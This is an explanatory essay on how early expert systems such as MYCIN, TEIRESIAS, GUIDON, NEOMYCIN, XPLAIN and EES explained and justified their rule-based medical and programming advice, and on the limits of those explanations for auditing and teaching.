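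Davis wanted a description of the control structure that the explanation routines could read, as they already read the rules. The interpreter's source code was unsuitable because it has too much detail about implementation and too little about purpose. For example, the LISP operation `CAR` returns the first element of a list, but programmers often use it inside a loop to mean the next element, and the code looks the same in both cases. Programmers could define two functions, `FIRST` and `NEXT`, that both perform `CAR`, so that the name shows which meaning they intended. They could also annotate the code or a flowchart with the reasons for each part. Davis calls the annotation schemes very speculative. He had taken some small steps toward a readable description with meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. The existing explanation routines could print them.

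This limit also affected the expert. Some rule writers had ordered the clauses so that MYCIN would look into one attribute before another, and MYCIN kept no record of which rules these were. An expert who reordered the clauses to tidy a rule could change the program's behaviour, because the English text didn't show that the order mattered.

TEIRESIAS also interprets "why" in only one way, so the doctor cannot ask, for instance, why a gram-negative rod caught in hospital is likely to be *Pseudomonas*.

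### What an audit of the rules can miss

Tracing works well when the fault is in a particular place. The expert can reject a rule that TEIRESIAS shows him or discover, as he did with Albert Hall, that no rule covers the case. Tracing also reveals some conflicts between rules. When a doctor asks how MYCIN established that an organism is facultative, TEIRESIAS lists Rule 027, with 0.8 in favour, and Rule 033, with 0.2 against, and gives the total of 0.6.

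Other conflicts never appear in a trace. Rule 050, which the expert approved, gives 0.7 for Enterobacteriaceae if the patient caught a facultative gram-negative rod in hospital. Rule 037, as printed elsewhere in *Explanation*, gives 0.8 if the patient caught it elsewhere. (The two probably belong to different versions of MYCIN, since Rule 037 would have filled the gap in Albert Hall's case.) A system with both rules would ask where the patient caught the infection, then reach nearly the same conclusion either way. But the rules can't both succeed for one organism, so no single consultation would reveal how little the question matters, and somebody would have to compare the rules directly to notice it.

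The audit also starts from an answer that the expert thinks is wrong. If MYCIN identifies the right bacterium for a bad reason, he has no cause to check how it reached that answer. Even in the published session, he might have asked more about Rule 184, which suggests *Pseudomonas* when the category is unknown. The new rule stopped Rule 184 from applying but added no evidence against *Pseudomonas*.

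This kind of audit is weakest against a fault that all the rules share. Davis says that TEIRESIAS assumes the control structure is already debugged and the basic approach is acceptable, so the expert only has to add knowledge to the program. Suppose two rules each give a certainty of 0.6 for the same bacterium, and both rest on the same laboratory finding. MYCIN's formula treats them as separate evidence and raises the total to 0.84. TEIRESIAS would ask the expert whether each rule was correct, and he could truthfully say yes both times. He would have no rule to correct, because the error is in how MYCIN combines them.

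Rule models don't help here, because TEIRESIAS builds them from the same rules. If every rule about category ignored the patient's recent travel, TEIRESIAS would not check a new rule for a clause about travel. The model might even encourage experts to repeat the omission, since TEIRESIAS would flag a new rule for leaving out a usual clause but not for leaving out travel.

### Evidence from outside the demonstration

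The Albert Hall session shows that the parts of TEIRESIAS could work together on a real set of rules, but it is weak evidence that physicians could use the program unaided. Davis knew which rule was missing because he had removed it, and TEIRESIAS greets the expert as "Dr. Davis". The printed session also seems to combine several runs, since the opening is dated November 1976, the patient falls ill in December 1977, and the rerun is dated December 1975. To his credit, Davis chose an example in which TEIRESIAS at first misinterprets the new rule.

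There is little evidence from outside such sessions. Experts were puzzled by old rules, which suggests that people did read the translated rules and notice odd ones, and that is part of what an audit requires. MYCIN's rule set more than doubled between 1975 and 1978, but this growth doesn't show how many rules physicians entered through TEIRESIAS. The explanations rest on the assumption that MYCIN's way of reasoning is intuitive enough for a summary of its steps to make sense to users. *Explanation* says that Davis had not formally tested this assumption.

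The best sign of TEIRESIAS's practical value is that the Stanford group built many of its features into EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, which other developers could fill with rules for a different subject. These features did not depend on medicine. Only a trial with physicians could show how often a physician could find a fault that nobody had planted, and how often the resulting rule was right for the next patient.

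## Why did rules that diagnosed well fail to teach students?

Physicians could correct MYCIN's rules because they already knew the medicine. William Clancey, a computer scientist in the MYCIN group, wanted to use the same rules to teach medical students, who didn't yet know it. The rules seemed ready to use for teaching because MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations and its designers had always meant its explanations to educate inexperienced users. Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON around the rules and described it in his 1979 doctoral dissertation, *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial Dialogue*.

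### A tutor built on MYCIN's rules

A student can learn a little from MYCIN by typing WHY and HOW. But Clancey, in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, calls it a passive teacher, because the student would have to ask an exhaustive series of questions to find all its lines of reasoning. GUIDON teaches more actively. MYCIN first solves a case from its library, and GUIDON then gives the student the patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports. The student plays the consultant, asking for more facts and proposing diagnoses, and GUIDON compares both with MYCIN's.

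In a typical case, about a fifth of MYCIN's 450 or so rules contribute to a conclusion and hundreds of others fail, which is far too many to discuss. GUIDON therefore has its own rules about teaching. One of them scores a medical rule by how much it would change the current conclusion, from 0.05 if it adds only insignificant evidence to 0.90 if it strongly contradicts an earlier belief. GUIDON also estimates which of MYCIN's conclusions the student has probably reached, from clues such as the complexity of the rule and the student's year of medical school. It models the student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's rules, with simple variations, so it cannot represent understanding that goes beyond them.

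In one published session, a student working on the case of a burned patient with suspected meningitis asks how the burn is relevant. GUIDON answers that Rule 578 uses it to conclude that *Pseudomonas* may be present. When the student types HELP, GUIDON finds that one clause of Rule 578, whether the infection is bacterial, is still open, and suggests finding out the type of infection next. GUIDON derives these responses from the rules that MYCIN runs, and it can turn the same rule into a hint, a summary or a quiz question.

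An expert had written a justification for Rule 578, explaining that a severe burn is sterile at first, that gram-negative bacteria dominate it by the third day, and that they have invaded the tissue underneath by the fifth. GUIDON could show this explanation to a student but could not reason from it to answer further questions, because the program stored it only as text.

In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) recalls that he thought he was simply putting MYCIN's explanation facility to a new use, and was completely surprised by how little it could do for a student. His evidence comes from a close study of the rules and long conversations with physicians. He reports no measurements of what students learned from GUIDON, so his analysis shows what the rules lack but not how much this hindered any particular student.

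### What Rule 543 leaves out

Clancey works through a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The user types WHY three times. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, which will help to determine whether he has received corticosteroids, which it needs for this rule:

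```
RULE 543
IF    the infection which requires therapy is meningitis, and
      only circumstantial evidence is available, and
      the type of the infection is bacterial, and
      the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  there is evidence that the organisms might be
      E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1)
```

The student now knows which rule needs the answer, but not what steroids have to do with *E. coli* or why a doctor would bring them up at this point. Clancey sorts the knowledge that would answer such questions into strategy, structure and support.

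| Kind of knowledge | What it consists of | For Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A plan for the order in which to take up goals and possible diagnoses | Look for factors that would widen the list of suspects |
| Structure | The categories that connect the plan to the medicine | Steroids compromise the host; in bacterial meningitis, a compromised host suggests unusual organisms |
| Support | The reason why the rule is sound | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

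Structure is the least obvious of these. A student can't use a plan such as "consider the unusual causes" without knowing which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. MYCIN had no list of them, and its knowledge base did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The support for the rule is also incomplete. In Clancey's diagram, steroids expose the patient to the Enterobacteriaceae. This accounts for *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which belong to that family, but not for *Pseudomonas*, which is outside it. A student who had only the rule couldn't tell that one of its three conclusions needs a further reason.

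In an edited version of the analysis, Clancey adds that certainty factors in rules like this one combine how strongly the evidence points to a bacterium with how important it is to consider that bacterium when choosing treatment. A student who sees 0.4 beside *E. coli* can't tell how much of that number reflects the expert's belief that it is present and how much reflects the danger of missing it.

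### The tetracycline rule

A much shorter rule, which forbids doctors to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, had puzzled Clancey since his first months on the project. He knew what every word meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. He recalls writing an essay in April 1975 that asked why it was so hard to understand.

His later analysis puts three steps between the child's age and the prohibition:

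```
tetracycline in a young child
   -> the drug settles in growing bone (chelation)
   -> the teeth discolour
   -> an undesirable change in the body
   -> don't give tetracycline
```

The discoloration is permanent, and the objection to it is mainly social. Neither the chemistry nor the social judgement is anywhere in MYCIN.

Adding these steps to the knowledge base would help, but someone could still question each one, asking how the drug settles in the bone, which molecules or ions take part, and under what conditions. Every answer is a smaller step that needs its own justification, and the expansion soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Medicine has no natural last step, and as Clancey points out, the choice of these three intermediate steps is arbitrary.

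Most people nevertheless feel satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth. Clancey thinks this is because the explanation has reached something familiar, since everybody understands why people don't want black teeth. Where an explanation can stop therefore depends on what the learner already knows and how deeply she needs to understand.

This leads him to conclude that explaining a rule often means making it more general. Rule 500, which interprets the protein level in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, has five ranges of values and 18 certainty factors. The expert summarized it by saying that a level below 40 makes him think of a virus, and one above 100 of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. His summary rested on a broader idea, that low protein suggests an acute process and high protein a severe or long one. That idea rested in turn on the principle that infection in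 the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. A student could remember any of these statements more easily than the rule's ranges and certainty factors.

Another rule infers three likely bacteria from a white blood cell count below 2.5. Clancey's expansion first moves to wider categories and then narrows again:

```
white count below 2.5
   -> leukopenia (too few white cells)
   -> immunosuppression
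   -> compromised host
   -> infection by organisms that normally live in the body
   -> gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae
   -> E. coli, Pseudomonas and Klebsiella
```

The middle of the chain is also part of the reasoning behind Rule 543, so a student who understands one of the rules already understands most of the other. MYCIN can't show students this overlap because it stores the two rules separately and has no term for leukopenia.

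*Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that adjusts the detail of its explanations to the user's expertise. Each medical concept has a complexity score, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions only concepts that score between the user's rating and two points above it. A user at level 3 who asks how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones is told only that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asks for more detail, the program adds that bone is breaking down and that calcium builds up in the urine. A user at level 7 who asks about the bone is told about cyclic-AMP, a signalling molecule, and osteoclasts, the cells that break bone down.

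The prototype improves on the numbered WHY command from TEIRESIAS, which Wallis and Shortliffe say people seldom used because they had to specify the level of detail themselves. But the builders still decide where the chain ends, and they can write a short justification there as plain text, much like the paragraph about burns.

Knowing the justification for a rule helps a doctor learn it and also recognize when not to follow it. A doctor who knows that tetracycline is withheld from children because it damages their teeth can still prescribe it when an infection might kill the child. MYCIN has no basis for making that exception. Clancey also describes an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area, so patients who had never been to the valley fell ill. A physician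 who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but a rule based on where the patient had travelled would have missed them.

### Two senses of "compiled"

Physicians struggled to justify their own rules, so Clancey concluded that for the most part they had not built them from reasoning steps. The word "compiled" may therefore mislead, since it suggests that an expert once took the steps in the tetracycline rule and later stopped mentioning them.

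Clancey still calls MYCIN's rules "compiled", but in the weaker sense that somebody can expand them into steps. This makes no claim about how the expert arrived at a rule. Even if the expert learned the causal story incompletely, or never learned it, somebody else who knew the story could expand the rule. In the edited version, Clancey instead calls the rules "optimizations that leave out unnecessary steps". The earlier wording seems safer, because "leave out" again suggests that the steps were once there.

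Because of this difference, an expansion can show a student why the rule is sound, but it is poor evidence of how the expert thinks.

To show that expansion was possible, Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis from circumstantial evidence. Bacterial infections tend to follow one script, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the infection site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program restated the evidence in each rule as one or more steps of this script. For a rule that linked alcoholism to meningitis caused by *Diplococcus* (now usually called pneumococcus), it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs, and that the patient is a compromised host.

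Even then the student has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels from the lungs to the brain in the blood. The explanation is good because it relates many rules to one story, but Clancey got that story by studying the subject, and the program did not derive it from the rules.

Clancey argues that rewriting the rules so that MYCIN itself reasoned through the script would make it a worse diagnostician, because doctors often can't confirm the intermediate steps. They usually infer how the organism entered the body from the diagnosis, so they can't use the route as a clue to the diagnosis. In his account, doctors turn to the causal story when a finding is very unusual, or after the diagnosis, to check that everything fits. If a bacterium from the mouth turns up in the heart, for instance, they ask about recent dental work. Students need the story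 to make sense of new associations, but they would be slow at ordinary cases if they always reasoned from it. A system may therefore need to keep both the rules that are best for diagnosing and the steps that are best for teaching.

### The plan hidden in the rules

Rule 535, one of the 40, concerns alcoholism:

```
RULE 535
IF    1) the infection which requires therapy is meningitis, and
      2) only circumstantial evidence is available, and
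      3) the type of meningitis is bacterial, and
      4) the patient is over 17, and
      5) the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  the bacteria responsible might be
      Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

Only clause 5 is evidence about the bacteria. Clause 4, which Clancey calls a screening clause, stops MYCIN from asking whether a young child drinks. A student could easily read it as a medical claim that adults are more prone to this kind of meningitis. The clause also rests on a social assumption that is sometimes false. It fails for a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, so Rule 535 never takes the drinking into account.

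Screening clauses rest on different relations. MYCIN checks that a blood count is available before it uses the white cell count because the white cell count is part of the blood count, and it checks for surgery before neurosurgery because neurosurgery is a kind of surgery. The rule language had no way to label these relations. Rule writers sometimes wrote a screen as a separate rule instead, for example that a patient who has had no surgery has had no cardiac surgery.

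The order of clauses 1 and 3 reflects a plan. MYCIN works through the clauses from the top, so it determines whether the patient has meningitis before it determines whether the meningitis is bacterial. Swapping the clauses would leave the rule logically the same, but MYCIN would take up the kind of meningitis first. To find the whole plan, Clancey had to draw a tree of the goals that the rules set and list them in the order in which MYCIN settles them. MYCIN first determines whether there is an infection, then which infection, then, after examining any cultures, whether it is bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. No rule in MYCIN states this sensible progression from the general to the specific, though GUIDON's developers found that human teachers do spell out such plans to students.

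MYCIN tries its rules in numerical order rather than following a diagnostic plan. It considers alcoholism before steroids, for example, because rule 535 comes before rule 543. In one consultation that Clancey prints, it asks about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, two infections of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. The question about alcohol bears on *Diplococcus*, but MYCIN doesn't return to that organism until it asks about the spleen four questions later. This sequence would not teach a student how to question a patient.

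| What the student observes | Why it happens |
|---|---|
| MYCIN checks that the patient is over 17 before considering alcoholism | The rule author wanted to avoid a pointless question |
| MYCIN establishes meningitis before considering whether it is bacterial | The clause order carries a plan, from general to specific |
| MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroids | Rule 535 has a lower number than Rule 543 |

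The reasoning trace records all of these in the same form, as goals, clauses and rules in the order MYCIN took them up. The WHY command always gives the student an accurate answer, but the answer doesn't show whether that order is worth copying.

Some rules look strange for a similar reason. If nobody knows whether an organism needs oxygen and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago, Rule 086 suggests two types of oxygen requirement, each with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN tries this rule only after the ordinary rules have failed to settle the question, on the reasoning that an organism that has not shown up yet may grow slowly. A reader who sees only the rule may think it treats ignorance as evidence.

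Clancey found hidden strategy in programs that did not use MYCIN's format. MOLGEN, which plans experiments in molecular genetics, looks for differences first, then sketches a plan and refines it. It encodes this approach as priority numbers, so an explanation program could report only that one task had a higher priority than another.

### NEOMYCIN

MYCIN could already express strategy through Davis's meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One meta-rule, for a pelvic abscess, recommends trying the rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before those that mention gram-positive rods. A program can print this meta-rule, but a student would learn the order without the reason for it. Clancey finds that it combines a general principle, to consider common causes first, with a medical fact, that Enterobacteriaceae are the more likely cause of pelvic infections. If each infection had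 its own meta-rule of this sort, they would all depend on the principle without stating it.

He and his colleagues therefore reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which keeps the two separate. Its meta-rules mention no particular disease. One of them is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". It comes after the meta-rule for common causes, and the system marks this order as deliberate. The medical facts are in a separate classification of diseases. When NEOMYCIN is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up the unusual causes there, finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and investigates each in turn.

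While investigating gram-negative rods, NEOMYCIN determines that a low white cell count would be relevant, but first asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host. MYCIN asked the same question about J. Smith because of two rules, neither of which states a strategy. One concludes that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed, and the other that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids. MYCIN could explain the question only as a step towards Rule 543. NEOMYCIN contains the knowledge needed for a better explanation: it asks broad questions before narrow ones, and being a compromised host covers several narrower conditions. A student can apply that explanation to other patients, including those for whom steroids are irrelevant.

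The reorganisation took many hours of consultation with the original rule authors, because nobody had recorded what the clauses were for. It also left gaps. The order of NEOMYCIN's own meta-rules makes it consider alternatives at one level of the classification before it goes deeper, and nothing in the system states that preference. Some other meta-rules are in an arbitrary order because Clancey had no theory of which should come first. And NEOMYCIN, like the other programs he examined, did not represent the support for its medical rules. (Swartout took a different approach to that gap with XPLAIN, which generates the advice program from recorded principles.)

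Strategy had the same problem as the tetracycline rule, because someone can always ask for the reason behind a reason. Clancey's example is the meta-rule for asking broad questions. The reason for it might be that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. If a programmer replaced the meta-rule with those conditions, the program would have to know how common every finding is and whether the doctor was in a hurry. It would also stop asking broad questions in other situations where they might have helped.

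### How much of the original claim is left

Clancey's analysis narrows the claim that MYCIN's rules explain its decisions but doesn't refute it. When MYCIN prints Rule 543 after using it, that rule did help produce the conclusion. Clancey also accepts that physicians really do make the rule's basic link, from steroids to certain bacteria. A doctor who knows why steroids matter can check the decision from the trace. People had hoped the same trace would also teach someone who doesn't know this, but it didn't.

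MYCIN's rules state neither its strategy nor its support, the reasons behind the rules, but only the strategy affects what the program does. Clancey could therefore work out the strategy from the rules and state it separately. However carefully somebody studied the tetracycline rule, they would never find the reason for it, which is the drug's effect on teeth. The strong claim that the representation already contains the explanation is therefore partly right for strategy, although an analyst has to extract it, but wrong for support, which somebody has to supply from outside.

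Clancey argues that most of the problems of tutoring also arise when a program explains itself to an inexperienced user. Maintainers face them too. A physician new to the project who wanted to change the protein table in Rule 500 would first need to know why its 18 numbers were right. Teaching is still a somewhat unfair test of MYCIN, since the program's job was to advise doctors. Clancey credits the simple, uniform rules for much of its success, because they let the group build and test it quickly.

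In 1993, Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support held up, but he now counted support as rationales written after the event. As circumstances changed, people could write any number of rationales for or against a rule, and a useful one would record what had been wrong with the rule's previous version. On this view, the account of discoloured teeth gives a reason for the tetracycline rule that somebody can weigh again when a child is dangerously ill, and doesn't complete the rule for good.

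He had also changed his mind about vague terms. In MYCIN, the word "significant" had gradually come to mean both that there was evidence of an infection and that a culture was free of contamination. In 1982 he blamed this on missing concepts and thought a more principled design would avoid it. In 1993 he thought such drift was inherent in how people revise their representations, so even a carefully built system would need people who remembered what its terms had come to mean.

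The larger change was in what Clancey thought students should learn. In the 1970s the group had found it hard to imagine teaching anything except MYCIN's rules. He later came to think that students also need to know how the model relates to medical practice outside it, which even a complete printout of NEOMYCIN would not show. For a classification of diseases, that includes why doctors classify diseases at all, what the classification glosses over, where experts disagree about it, and how to tell when it is misleading.

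He wrote that if he could start again, he would first show students some cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenge them to defeat it by bringing new cases from the clinic and explaining why it failed. He had not run this experiment, so nobody knows whether students would have learned more from it than from GUIDON. It would at least make good use of the printed rules, because a student who believed MYCIN was wrong about a patient could trace the conclusion to a rule and dispute it.

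## Can the missing reasons be recorded or rebuilt?

The reason for a rule such as MYCIN's ban on tetracycline for young children is usually in a textbook or known to whoever wrote the rule. Researchers in the 1980s tried two ways of adding such reasons to explanations. One was to have a program write the expert system and record why it wrote each step. The other was to leave the finished system unchanged and have a separate program work out a justification for each conclusion afterwards.

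### What the old Digitalis Advisor could explain

Swartout developed the first approach at M.I.T., starting from the Digitalis Advisor, which he had used in his informal trial of 1979. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a toxic dose is not much larger than a helpful one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. One danger is that digitalis raises the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood do the same. If these effects combine, several pacemakers may compete, and the heart can go into ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. A patient with low potassium or high calcium should therefore get less digitalis.

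The old Digitalis Advisor made these reductions and could translate its own code into English. Its translation of the calcium check said that a level above 10, or calcium given into a vein, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but didn't mention automaticity. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, it listed four steps. Three only updated internal lists, and the fourth set another factor to 0.67. A doctor would have had to guess that the program was about to cut the dose by a third.

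The questions that users asked in the trial fell into three main types:

| Type of question | Example from the trial | What a program needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| About the method | How did the program calculate its target for the amount of drug in the body? | A translation of its code |
| About the justification | Why make a temporary reduction? | The medical knowledge behind the code |
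| About the meaning of a term | Is kidney function "stable" if it is abnormal but not changing? | A model of how the user's understanding of the term differs from the program's |

The old Advisor could already answer questions about its method. Swartout built a new system, XPLAIN, to answer requests for justification as well. XPLAIN does not deal with confusion over terms.

### From a principle to a dose

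XPLAIN contains an automatic programmer, called the Writer, which produces the advice program from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds facts, of the kind that medical students learn in class. Here is the part that matters for potassium and calcium, slightly simplified:

```
low potassium ----+
                  |
high calcium -----+--> raised automaticity --> ventricular fibrillation
                  |                            (dangerous)
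more digitalis ---+
```

Nothing in the model specifies what to do about any of this. That knowledge is in the domain principles, which resemble what students later pick up on the wards. One principle, with its variables in capitals, amounts to this:

```
GOAL       anticipate the toxicity of a DRUG
RATIONALE  a FINDING causes a DANGEROUS CHANGE, and
           more of the DRUG also causes that change
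METHOD     if the FINDING is present, reduce the dose of the DRUG
           otherwise, keep the dose as it is
```

The Writer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle above, whose goal matches, and searches the domain model for every finding that fits the rationale. The finding also can't be the raised digitalis level itself, each finding counts only once, and its effect must at least add to the drug's. Low potassium and high calcium both qualify, so the Writer fills in the method twice, producing one instruction to reduce the dose if potassium is low and another to reduce it if calcium is high.

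Some patients have both problems, and neither instruction covers the combination. The Writer treats handling the combination as another goal and finds a principle for running the two checks in sequence, so that the second reduction starts from the dose the first one produced. This principle applies only if having both findings is worse than having one and neither finding causes the other. If one caused the other, the program would reduce the dose twice for a single underlying problem. The Writer must also make each reduction by multiplying, since repeated subtraction could produce a dose below zero.

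In one printed case, the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. If his potassium had also been low, and the factor for potassium were 0.8 too, the dose would have been 0.16.

The Writer continues until every goal has become a built-in operation such as multiplication. It keeps the whole tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure, along with the facts that matched each rationale.

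### From the dose back to a justification

When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level, the doctor can type "why?". XPLAIN assembles its answer from three places:

| What the answer tells the doctor (paraphrased) | Where XPLAIN gets it |
|---|---|
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity | The goal above this step |
| Low potassium raises automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and more digitalis raises automaticity too | The rationale, with the matching facts filled in |
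| So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose | The method, filled in the same way |

If the doctor then asks why the program is asking for the calcium level, XPLAIN leaves out the link from automaticity to fibrillation, because it keeps track of what it has already explained, and points out that calcium works the same way as potassium.

XPLAIN can also print the principle itself. When a user asked the old Advisor how it checked for sensitivity to digitalis, it listed seven steps, most of them in the form "I check sensitivity due to calcium". The list didn't show what made something a sensitivity or what would follow from finding one. XPLAIN's answer is that it looks for findings that cause a dangerous change which digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose for each. It then lists high calcium, low potassium and damaged heart muscle as the three findings it checks for. A doctor could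 use this to work out whether a fourth condition should be on the list.

The code still contains the bookkeeping steps, but whoever writes a principle can mark a step as of interest only to programmers. All code that comes from the principle inherits the mark. If the program asks about a particular disturbance of the heart rhythm, a doctor who types "why?" is told that it is a highly specific sign of digitalis poisoning. A programmer can switch off the filter that hides marked steps and see that the program will record 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it isn't.

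In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout notes that the explanation routines did not differ greatly from those in the old Advisor. He credits the better explanations mainly to the refinement structure, which gave the routines more to translate into English.

### What automatic programming costs

Swartout at first thought that getting a computer to write an expert system would be much harder than writing one by hand, and he planned to write out the history of the program's design himself. He changed his mind as he worked, because a representation good enough for explaining the program turned out to contain most of what the Writer needed to produce it. He suspected that this was true in general, though in the shorter paper he called it a conjecture that still awaited "a final resolution".

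XPLAIN is limited evidence for the conjecture because it avoided several hard problems in automatic programming, including choosing between different ways of writing the same thing and recovering from a dead end. It also rewrote only portions of the old Advisor. It left out, among other parts, the routines for judging whether the drug was helping and the model of how the body excretes it. Swartout expected that finishing the rewrite would take a fair amount of programming but pose no major conceptual problems.

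Another worry is that the method can change the program it is supposed to explain, though in at least one case the change was an improvement. The old Advisor assumed that myxedema, like low potassium, made patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout's group tried to fit myxedema into the new system, they realised that its effect did not add to the others in the way the principles required. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema instead slows the excretion of digitalis through the kidneys, so that the drug builds up in the body. It therefore belonged in the model of excretion.

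The old program's printout accurately described each step of the reduction for myxedema. Nobody noticed the mistake until someone had to give a reason for the reduction in a form that a computer could check. That is a good argument for recording reasons even if no user ever asks for them.

Swartout also lists things that XPLAIN could not explain. It couldn't show doctors the conditions on its principles, even though one of them, whether two findings add to each other's effects, is plainly a medical question. It also couldn't indicate how much its advice mattered. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the program recommends a dose in three hours. A doctor who followed this exactly would have to wake the patient at 2 a.m., even though a few hours either way make little difference because digitalis stays in the body for so long. Swartout thought it would be better to have the program display this information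 than to fill it with rules about hospital routine.

One of his proposed extensions would have deliberately made the explanations less faithful. Teachers often begin with a simplified account that is strictly false, and he noticed that old versions of a program could supply such "white lies". An earlier Advisor had cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one varied the reduction according to how low the potassium was. The system could describe the threshold first and the sliding scale afterwards. This seems reasonable for teaching, provided the student also hears the second explanation, but an auditor who was given the first could go looking for a threshold that the current program doesn't use.

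### When the recorded reason is the real one

When a program written by XPLAIN advises on a patient, it compares the potassium level with a threshold and multiplies the dose. It computes nothing about automaticity. The justification describes an earlier step, when the Writer added the potassium check because of what the domain model contained about automaticity. It is a faithful account of how the check got there only to the extent that the code came from the principles.

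Some of it may not. XPLAIN lets programmers write parts of a system by hand, and it can translate those parts into English, but it has no derivation from which to justify them. If a programmer edited the Writer's code directly, the refinement structure would still hold the old reasons, and the explanations could become false without anybody noticing. (Swartout's intended procedure was to change the model or the principles and run the Writer again, which avoids this.)

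The numbers are a more important exception, because the Writer prompts the developer for constants such as the 0.8 for high calcium. The recorded derivation therefore gives a reason for reducing the dose but not for the size of the reduction. If the developer had typed 0.4 by mistake, the program would have halved the correct dose and printed the same justification.

A recorded reason can explain little, as in the part of the program that assesses digitalis poisoning. The cardiologists Swartout consulted sorted the signs of poisoning into highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific ones. The program gives these classes weights of 4, 2 and 1 and adds up the results. To reproduce this scheme, which the old Advisor had also used, the developers added the class of each sign to the domain model as a fact. When XPLAIN tells a doctor that it is asking about a sign because the sign is highly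 specific, it is repeating a label the developers entered. The doctor may find that a good reason for the question, but it doesn't explain why the weight is 4 rather than 3.

The developers also knew roughly what program they wanted, since they were trying to capture the intent of an existing one, and they chose facts and principles from which the Writer could derive it. XPLAIN's justifications are therefore the new program's reasons. The people who wrote the original Advisor may have had different reasons, as the case of myxedema suggests.

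A faithful justification can be false. If the domain model contained a mistaken link between some harmless finding and automaticity, the Writer would produce a needless dose reduction, and XPLAIN would justify it by citing that link. This is the best outcome for an auditor, because the explanation contains the statement that a cardiologist would dispute.

### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, where he and his colleagues developed these ideas into a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, or EES. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) added the goal of making systems easier to maintain. They argued that failing to record the knowledge and reasoning behind a design makes a system harder both to explain and to maintain. Swartout, Paris and Moore write in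 *Explanations in knowledge systems* that the framework concentrates on three aspects of a design: the justifications for a system's actions, its general strategies for solving problems, and its terminology.

The project's final report, by Paris, *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates the framework with an adviser for people who write programs in LISP. One of its recommendations is to replace the instruction `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` can only store it in a simple variable, which is a place in memory named by a single symbol, while `setf` can also store it in places such as the first element of a list. An ordinary expert system would contain just the rule "replace `setq` with `setf`". EES derives the recommendation in steps like these:

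```
make the program easier to maintain
  -> apply transformations that improve maintainability
  -> apply the local ones, which involve a single expression
  -> apply local ones whose new form has a more general use
     than the old form
  -> replace setq with setf
```

XPLAIN's Writer mainly filled in the variables of a general principle with particular facts. EES can also restate a goal when none of its plans fits. In this derivation, it first splits the transformations into local ones and ones that affect several places in a program, which together cover every case. It then replaces "improve maintainability" with the domain model's definition of that phrase, and finally turns a goal about a set of transformations into a separate goal for each member. It records every restatement, so it can explain how a vague aim led to a specific instruction.

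EES also records its own explanations, which lets it hold a simple conversation. In the published example, the user asks why he should make the replacement, and EES answers that it will make his program easier to maintain. When he types "Why?" again, EES interprets this as a question about its last answer, which is how most people would mean it, and explains that `setf` has a more general use. MYCIN would have interpreted it as a question about the next goal up. The user then asks what a generalized variable is and gets a definition. When he replies "Huh?", EES gives him examples instead, because its record shows that it has just given a definition.

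A system that defines its terms on request deals with part of the problem that XPLAIN did not address. The doctor who was puzzled by "stable" kidney function could have asked it what the word meant, but a doctor who was confident of the wrong meaning would not have thought to ask.

Paris claims that EES explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate" because the system generates them from its underlying knowledge. This guarantees that the text matches the knowledge base, but not that the knowledge is correct, and in this example the knowledge is open to dispute. EES defines a transformation as improving maintainability if the new form has a more general use than the old one. Paris concedes that some programmers would deny that `setf` makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that the rationale matters most to them. She is right that they can now see which premise they reject. But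 the system offers no evidence for that premise, and a user who keeps typing "Why?" will eventually reach a point where its builders recorded no further reason.

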